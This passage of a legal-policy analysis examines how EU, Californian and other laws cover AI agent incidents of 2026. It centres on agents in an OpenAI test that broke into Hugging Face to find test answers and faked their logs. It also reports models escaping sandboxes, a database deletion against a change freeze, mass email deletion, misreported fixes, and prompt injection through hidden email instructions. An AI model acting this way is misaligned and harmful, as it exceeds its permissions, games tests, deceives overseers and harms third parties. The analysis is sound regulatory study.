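SB 53 therefore covers unreleased models more clearly than the AI Act does. But its compute threshold is ten times higher, and it requires internal-use summaries only from companies with enough revenue. SB 53 also doesn't define "internal use." A company that has a model write its software is clearly using the model, but it's debatable whether testing a model counts as use.

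### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of its usual safeguards off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in the test gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, largely to find answers to the test. According to Mission Local's account of the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

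Which models took part matters for the legal analysis. The main one was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, played a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

### Two models under one European law

The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models had applied for almost a year by then. GPT-5.6 Sol was very probably subject to them, because OpenAI sells it and a flagship model of 2026 was likely trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP. The duties last for the model's whole life, so they plausibly cover what it does in an internal test. OpenAI had to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control beforehand. Afterwards, it had to report the event if GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it amounted to a serious incident. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity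 breaches as serious incidents.

The research model, which did most of the damage, was probably outside these rules because OpenAI had not placed it on the market and did not plan to. The guidelines refer to models that a company uses to carry out a process, and OpenAI was testing this model, not using it to run the tests. So the model would probably fall outside the rules even if the testing is essential to OpenAI's products because it helps the company decide which safeguards they need.

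The rest of European AI law would not have applied either. The high-risk duties do not take effect before December 2027, and attacking software is not on the list of high-risk uses. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about people, and the agents made no such decisions.

### The incident report that California did not require

SB 53 was in force, and OpenAI is a large frontier developer by revenue. Both models presumably passed 10^26 operations, since OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The outcome then turned on the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

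- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their modification or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

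Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its elements soon after OpenAI's disclosure. They thought deception was arguable, since the agents might simply have used every means they had to solve the task, and public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide it. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because a break-in with limited losses is far less severe than mass injury.

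The exception for evaluations is disputed. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that the test was designed to elicit attacks on software in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception.

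At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that METR's findings, published on 26 August, show that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception considerably easier to argue. The third element remains doubtful, although OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about agents that can take dangerous actions no human directed. The office did not change its position in its later statement to Mission Local, and no court has interpreted the definition.

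A mandatory report would have given the state little information anyway. According to CounselStack's text of the reporting provision, it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, so the report would have been due in California by 4 August. It published a first account on 21 July, within even New York's 72-hour limit.

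New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. If the same break-in happened in January 2027, when both states' laws will be in force, their authorities would face the same doubts about whether it counts as one.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Did it apply to OpenAI? | Deciding criterion | When the duty arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic-risk models: GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, but without fines | Very probably | Compute, and sale in the EU | Risk assessment before harm; incident report after |
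| Same EU duties: research model | Yes, but without fines | Probably not | No placing on the market | None |
| EU high-risk rules | No | No | Use not listed | None |
| California, safety framework and internal-use summaries | Yes | Yes, if testing counts as internal use for the summaries | Compute and revenue | Before harm |
| California, incident report | Yes | The state says no | Severity of harm; deception | After the event |
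| New York and Illinois | No | Not yet | As in California | As in California |

South Korea's duties, which cover a model's life cycle, were also in force. Whether they applied to the two models depends on the models' compute and on further criteria in a decree.

### What brought the event into scope

No duty in the table depended on the systems being agents. Where a law applied, it was because of the size of the training run, combined with revenue in California or sale in Europe. California's duties would have been the same if OpenAI had kept the research model in a chat window with no tools. California would have had no rule for an identical attack by a company's agents if their model had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

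Agency matters under SB 53 only once a company is covered. Two of the law's catastrophic risks, unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, closely match the Hugging Face break-in. But they trigger an incident report only if the harm is very high or the model deceives its developer. A company would not have to report a break-in by agents that made no effort to hide, however independently they acted, unless the break-in caused injury or enormous losses.

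The duties that apply before harm are better suited to agents, but in California they leave much to the company. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts developers to design their own risk management and gives the state ways to verify their claims. The law required OpenAI to have a safety framework and assess the risk that its models would circumvent oversight. No public evidence shows whether its assessment covered agents that communicate across supposedly separate tests. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

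### When several companies are involved

OpenAI trained the models, designed the test and ran the agents, so a law addressed to developers covered the right company. Such a law would work less well if a security firm rented access to GPT-5.6 Sol, ran a similar test and lost control of its agents. The firm would not be a frontier developer, because it trained nothing. OpenAI would still have the duty to report, but the 15 days would begin only when it discovered the incident, which might never happen.

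The victim of an attack by an AI model may notice it before the model's developer does. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on 16 July, several days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. But at that point it could not have named the model or the developer, and it had no reason to know whether the attacker fell under SB 53. California's older data breach rules, as KQED notes, require the hacked company itself to disclose a breach.

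### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta reported a similar case. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The outcome under EU law would depend on whether each model was already on the market, so two equally serious break-ins by the same company's models could have different legal results.

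California's exception for evaluations would clearly matter in a case like an earlier Anthropic test. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. KQED reports that the model did so and then built its own route to the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape, so the exception would probably have covered it even if the model had used deception. The model took the further steps without being asked, so they are harder to excuse as part of the test, but they harmed nobody.

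In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a case from May in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website, as Mission Local recounts. SB 53 did not cover this case either, and the public learned of it from journalists several months later. Harm to a German website would not by itself have brought the model under the AI Act's rules for providers, which depend on where the company supplies the model.

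### Official responses

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in comes from OpenAI and from investigators it invited. OpenAI limited the period that METR and Redwood could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says it began on 26 June. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced a state inquiry, which could go further. Members of Congress have demanded records with little success.

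When the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI already had duties under the EU's AI Act, but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until 2 August. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence". A Commission official said the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The office is small for the task, with 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team. It could use its new powers to find out how OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, but the research model's position under the Act would remain uncertain.

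Legislators have mostly looked at the gap between testing and release. On 4 September the lawmakers who wrote the Californian, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the Californian law, also believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in.

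OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, since the agents did both. The amendment would define the event by what the model does instead of by the number of casualties, which is much closer to an agency trigger than anything in the current law. But it would still apply only to frontier developers, and it might not cover an agent that wiped another company's servers without reading anything confidential.

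Arnold and Llerena would widen the reporting duty further, basing it on whether an event gives the government new information about risk, such as an unexpected ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Arnold and Llerena would also shift the focus from release to models that companies use only internally, because developers are usually the first to use their most capable models and may do so with fewer safeguards.

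This proposal would burden companies with reporting many events that turn out to be harmless. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by using periodic reports, and by accepting a simple initial notice when a full report would interfere with stopping the damage. Periodic reports have another advantage. If a developer had to report only what its own risk assessments found, and no law set a minimum standard for those assessments, it could avoid reporting by assessing less.

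## Which rules reach capable narrow agents and weak autonomous systems

California's reporting duties, and the proposals to widen them, cover developers of the largest models. But an agent can also do damage if it excels at only one task, or if it is mediocre at many tasks but has access to a bank account. Five cases show how the triggers treat such systems.

- The frontier agent is a leading general-purpose model with a web browser, a command line and permission to act alone.
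- The narrow expert agent does one job better than any person and doesn't ask for approval. It could be a controller that runs a cement kiln, or a program that bids for advertising space in online auctions.
- The small open-weight agent is a model that anyone can download, in a scaffold with access to e-mail and a payment card.
- The fixed script follows instructions that a programmer wrote, such as deleting old files every night. It learns nothing.
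- The answering model is the frontier model in a plain chat window, without tools.

The table is based on the law as of late 2026, including the high-risk duties that begin in December 2027 and August 2028. It assumes that training the frontier model took more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Trigger | Frontier agent | Narrow expert agent | Small open-weight agent | Fixed script | Answering model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
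| Training compute (10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in US states) | Yes, above both | No, its model isn't general-purpose, whatever its compute | No, about 1.8 × 10^24 | No, it has no training | Yes, above both |
| EU general-purpose model | Yes, it does many tasks | No, it does one kind of task | Probably, it writes text and exceeds 10^23 | No, it contains no model | Yes, it does many tasks |
| EU transparency rules | Yes, when it deals with people | No, it deals with machines or auctions | Yes, when it writes to people | No, it isn't an AI system | Yes, it talks to people |
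| EU high-risk class | Yes, unless its provider consistently excludes the listed uses | Only as a safety component | Yes, unless its provider consistently excludes the listed uses | No, it isn't an AI system | Yes, unless its provider consistently excludes the listed uses |
| Rules on decisions about people | Only if it makes them | No, it sets temperatures or prices | Only if it makes them | Only if it makes them, but it needn't learn | Only if people follow its answers without real review |
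| Sector rules on autonomy | Only in a covered sector | Controller: only in a covered machine. Bidder: no, its market has no such rules | Only in a covered sector | Only in a covered sector, but it needn't learn | No, it takes no actions |
| Osogami's proposed limit on actions in a row | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the limit is for AI agents | No, it takes no actions |

The rules for models treat the frontier agent and the answering model alike, although only the agent can act. This is reasonable, because people can misuse answers and customers can later connect the answering model to tools. Leaving out the narrow expert agent is harder to justify, since it already acts and is better at its job than the people who might check it.

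Article 4 of the AI Act, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote, applies regardless of risk. It requires companies that provide or use any AI system to help their staff understand it. The advertising company must therefore take some measures to teach its employees about the bidding program, but Article 4 sets no level of understanding that they must reach.

### The expert in one domain

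Google has let an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors and chooses new settings, and a local control system checks them against safety limits before applying them. Google's system does one job and outputs control settings, so the EU's rules for models exclude it for the same reasons they exclude the Commission's hypothetical game-playing model.

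California's law would not cover such a system either, because its threshold applies only to foundation models. A kiln controller trained only on kiln data would not be a foundation model, even if its training took 10^27 operations.

The controller could still be high-risk because of what it controls. Even if it is meant only to save fuel, it is a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, which is plausible for a kiln that runs at well over 1,000 degrees.

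Besides being a safety component, the controller must belong to a product that needs an outside safety check under the laws in Annex I, or to critical infrastructure, which does not include cement production. If the kiln counts as machinery, its AI duties will come through the Machinery Regulation. A factory that writes its own controller for an existing kiln may well meet none of these conditions.

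Timing narrows the class further. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the new limits on the term "safety component" to 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties for critical infrastructure begin. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers identical units that the manufacturer sells later, so a controller that reaches the market early could stay outside the duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

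Even fewer rules apply to the bidding program. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading don't cover it, however fast it bids, because advertising space is not a financial instrument. Competition law could apply if several companies' programs coordinated their prices, and contract law will usually bind the company to its program's bids.

This gap is odd because the risk of a narrow agent is comparatively easy to assess in advance. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that the Act's method of assessing risk depends on a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity someone can estimate. Unlike an agent in a closed setting, a general agent undermines all three, because it does whatever its user needs and can combine actions in ways no developer anticipated.

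For such an agent, Faroldi suggests measuring risk as the probability-weighted sum of the constraints it may violate:

R = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here each p is the probability that the agent breaks one particular constraint during a run. If the kiln controller exceeds its temperature limit in one run out of 10,000 and uses a forbidden fuel mixture in one out of 2,000, then R = 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006. Over 10,000 runs, the factory should expect about six violations. The sum counts a dangerous overheating and a minor breach of the fuel rules equally, so a regulator would probably want to weight them by severity. The factory could calculate R before switching the controller on, but the AI Act does not require this unless the controller is high-risk.

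### A small model with an inbox and a payment card

Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, released the language model Qwen3-8B in April 2025. The model has 8.2 billion parameters, and Alibaba reports training the Qwen3 family on 36 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, pre-training took about

6 × (8.2 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The training compute of Alibaba's model is 18 times the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, but less than a fifth of the 10^25 FLOP that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk and less than a fiftieth of the American threshold. To reach 10^25 FLOP at the same size, Alibaba would have had to train the model on about 200 trillion tokens.

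Qwen3-8B is therefore very likely a general-purpose model with only the basic duties, and its open-source licence exempts it from some of those. According to the European Commission, the exemption requires a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model without monetisation. The developer must also publish the parameters, architecture and usage information. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that grants these rights.

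| Duty of a model provider | Free and open-source model without systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Exempt |
| Copyright policy | Still applies |
| Public summary of the training data | Still applies |

A licence that withholds any of these rights does not qualify, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so it would probably not qualify. Providers of many models called "open" may therefore have to supply the full documentation.

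The exemption is based on the idea that an open model is already transparent. Anyone can inspect its architecture, but a small business can't tell from the published parameters how often the model will obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in an e-mail. The two remaining duties cover copyright and training data, so they don't help with this either. Alibaba has until August 2027 to meet them because it released the model before August 2025.

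The scaffold has its own exemption under the AI Act, which does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or come under the bans or the transparency rules. *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Shapira and colleagues, describes how OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for building AI agents, connects a language model to lasting memory, tools, scheduled tasks and messaging services.

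Even if another company builds OpenClaw into a high-risk system, the amended Article 25 does not require OpenClaw's developers to sign an agreement to help that company comply. This exemption does not cover makers of general-purpose models, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, so Alibaba would have to cooperate.

That leaves whoever combines the model with the agent software. Suppose a travel agency in Ghent with three employees runs Qwen3-8B in OpenClaw and lets the agent answer customers' e-mails and pay hotels, but uses it for nothing on the AI Act's high-risk list. The Act requires the agency to make sure customers know they are writing to an AI system, but does not require it to cap payments, keep backups or review what the agent sends.

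*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about most deployed agents, because the Act's requirements on human oversight and robustness apply only to high-risk systems. A draft European cybersecurity standard contains suitable advice. According to Nannini and colleagues, it says that an e-mail agent, for example, should be able to read messages but not send or delete them. But the standard supports the high-risk duties, so the travel agency can ignore it.

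### General law as a fallback

The script falls outside every AI-specific category because the Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The bidding program is an AI system, but almost no duties apply to it, and the same is true of many industrial controllers. The travel agency has few AI-specific duties beyond disclosure. Any further regulation has to come from laws that don't depend on AI. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* describes the European result as a set of overlapping layers.

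Suppose a criminal sends the travel agency an e-mail with hidden instructions. The AI agent follows them, forwards 400 customers' passport scans and pays a false invoice for €6,000.

Data protection law is the most useful here. Under the GDPR, the travel agency is responsible for the passport scans and must protect them with appropriate security. It must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the leak. The GDPR applies to any automated processing and covers accidental destruction of personal data as well as disclosure, so a script that wiped the customer files by mistake could trigger the same duty to notify.

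The GDPR doesn't cover agents that handle only information unrelated to people, such as kiln settings or advertising bids. It also exempts individuals who process data for purely personal reasons. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes an agent that used a real person's photos for a fake profile. The exemption would probably not protect that agent's user, because publishing someone's data on the open internet usually goes beyond personal use.

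Computer-misuse law is much better suited to cases where a person aims an agent at a target than to cases where the agent finds one by itself. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence only if the person knows that it is unauthorised, and EU law also requires intent. If the travel agency's agent entered a hotel's booking system without anyone telling it to, the agency's staff would probably have committed no crime.

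Product liability is stricter because an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, property damage and the destruction of data they don't use professionally. The directive wouldn't cover the €6,000, which is a purely financial loss.

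It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. The travel agency assembled its own agent from free parts, so there may be no manufacturer to sue. A worker injured by a faulty commercial kiln controller would have a much better claim.

Negligence law fills some of these gaps. A claimant has to show that someone owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by falling below a reasonable standard. A customer could argue that a careful business would not let an untested agent attach passport scans to e-mails. But courts in several countries, including England, rarely award compensation for purely financial loss, and the customer has to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its owner may not understand. The Commission proposed a directive that would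 have eased this burden of proof for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Proof is harder when several agents are involved. The survey of security threats cites a comparative legal analysis that identified the spread of responsibility among agents as the leading under-regulated risk.

Two European security laws impose duties before harm occurs. NIS2 requires companies in important sectors, including cloud providers, to manage risks to their networks and report significant incidents, whether a neural network or a script caused them. The Cyber Resilience Act covers commercial software products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and the main design requirements apply from December 2027. Neither law depends on autonomy, but both could require an agent's maker or operator to limit its permissions.

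### Documented harms in 2025 and 2026

Simple automation caused the largest of these harms. In October 2025 an outage at Amazon's cloud business disrupted services at many companies, including Snapchat and Lloyds Bank, for more than 14 hours. Amazon attributes the outage to software that automatically updates internet addresses. One copy of the program was running late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set during routine cleanup, which left a major database service with no address. The software couldn't repair the error, so engineers had to fix it. Nothing in Amazon's account suggests that the software was a learning system, so no AI trigger would have applied.

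Agents built on language models have caused smaller losses. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though its user had ordered a freeze on changes. The user later recovered the data.

Several incidents in early 2026 involved the AI agent OpenClaw. In one, Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, had told her agent not to act without permission. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), her main inbox was so large that the software began summarising older parts of the conversation to save space, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent then deleted more than 200 e-mails while she typed orders to stop. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) adds that she couldn't stop it remotely and had to intervene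 in person.

Security failures affected more people. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) counts more than 1,800 installations that leaked passwords, access keys and other sensitive data. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) describes a separate flaw, ClawJacked, that let malicious websites take control of agents on people's own computers. The OECD's incident monitor generates its summaries with AI and does not present them as official views, so the details deserve some caution.

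These cases are weaker evidence about small models than they may seem, because the reports on Yue's inbox don't name the model. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports that the agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, both capable models. One agent, asked to delete a single confidential message, disabled its own e-mail program and reported the problem as solved.

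Anthropic's vending-machine agent, which ordered live fish for the Wall Street Journal's office, also ran on a strong model. Gardhouse and colleagues use the term "jaggedness" for the way a system can match people at some tasks and fail badly at others. An agent can therefore be weak at the task that goes wrong even if its model ranks among the best. No reliable count of harms from agents on small models seems to exist, partly because nobody is required to report most of them.

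### Whether the gap matters

The first argument for leaving weak autonomous systems alone is that serious deliberate harm, such as breaking into a well-defended network, usually takes many correct steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete a 30-step attack in about 4 per cent of attempts (0.9^30), while one that is right 99 per cent of the time would succeed in about 74 per cent. Real steps are not independent, and an agent can often retry, but low capability still protects people against harms that require skill.

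In most of the OpenClaw cases, the main victims had chosen to use the agent. They can learn from it, keep backups and withdraw permissions. Industrial sites are also protected by workplace safety law and by shutdown devices that don't depend on the controller's software. A general rule for weak agents would cover far more harmless programs than any authority could inspect. Supervisors with few staff arguably do more good by watching the strongest models.

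These arguments are weaker for accidents, because deleting a database takes no skill. An agent that makes one destructive mistake in every 10,000 actions and takes 100 actions a day will make one about every 100 days, which its owner can probably tolerate. If 50,000 businesses run the same agent, they will suffer about 500 such mistakes a day between them. Small models make such wide use easier, since they are cheap to run and anyone can copy them.

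A system with low capability can also be dangerous if it acts quickly or has broad permissions. Knight Capital's old trading function had no intelligence, but it could send orders faster than people could react. *Agents of Chaos* argues that language-model agents with enough access can turn small misunderstandings into irreversible actions. Faroldi adds that filtering a model's inputs and outputs is not enough, because a series of actions that each look innocent can still cause harm.

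The disagreement depends largely on whether the copies fail separately or together. If the 500 daily mistakes have unrelated causes and affect unrelated businesses, each loss is small, and backups, insurance and ordinary liability can deal with most of them. If one faulty update or hijacking flaw affects all 50,000 agents in the same hour, the businesses all lose their data at once, which also harms their suppliers and customers. ClawJacked was a flaw of this kind, though the reported damage was limited. Amazon's outage did cause a shared failure, because thousands of companies depended on a single automated process.

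This makes the gap a greater concern for popular scaffolds than for individual agents. A travel agency's mistake affects a few hundred people, while a mistake in the software it downloaded may affect everyone who uses it. The law protects users of such scaffolds particularly poorly, because the open-source exemptions relieve developers of most duties and users may have nobody to sue. The exemptions exist for a good reason, since volunteers would stop publishing free software if they had to answer for every use of it.

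Faroldi suggests that the Commission study mandatory insurance, backup liability for developers and compensation schemes for harm caused by general agents. Insurance might also suit small agents. A business would pay for cover instead of undergoing an inspection, and insurers would have reason to ask about payment limits, backups and permission to delete files. These affect the likely loss far more than the model's training compute does. But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and those records barely exist for small agents.
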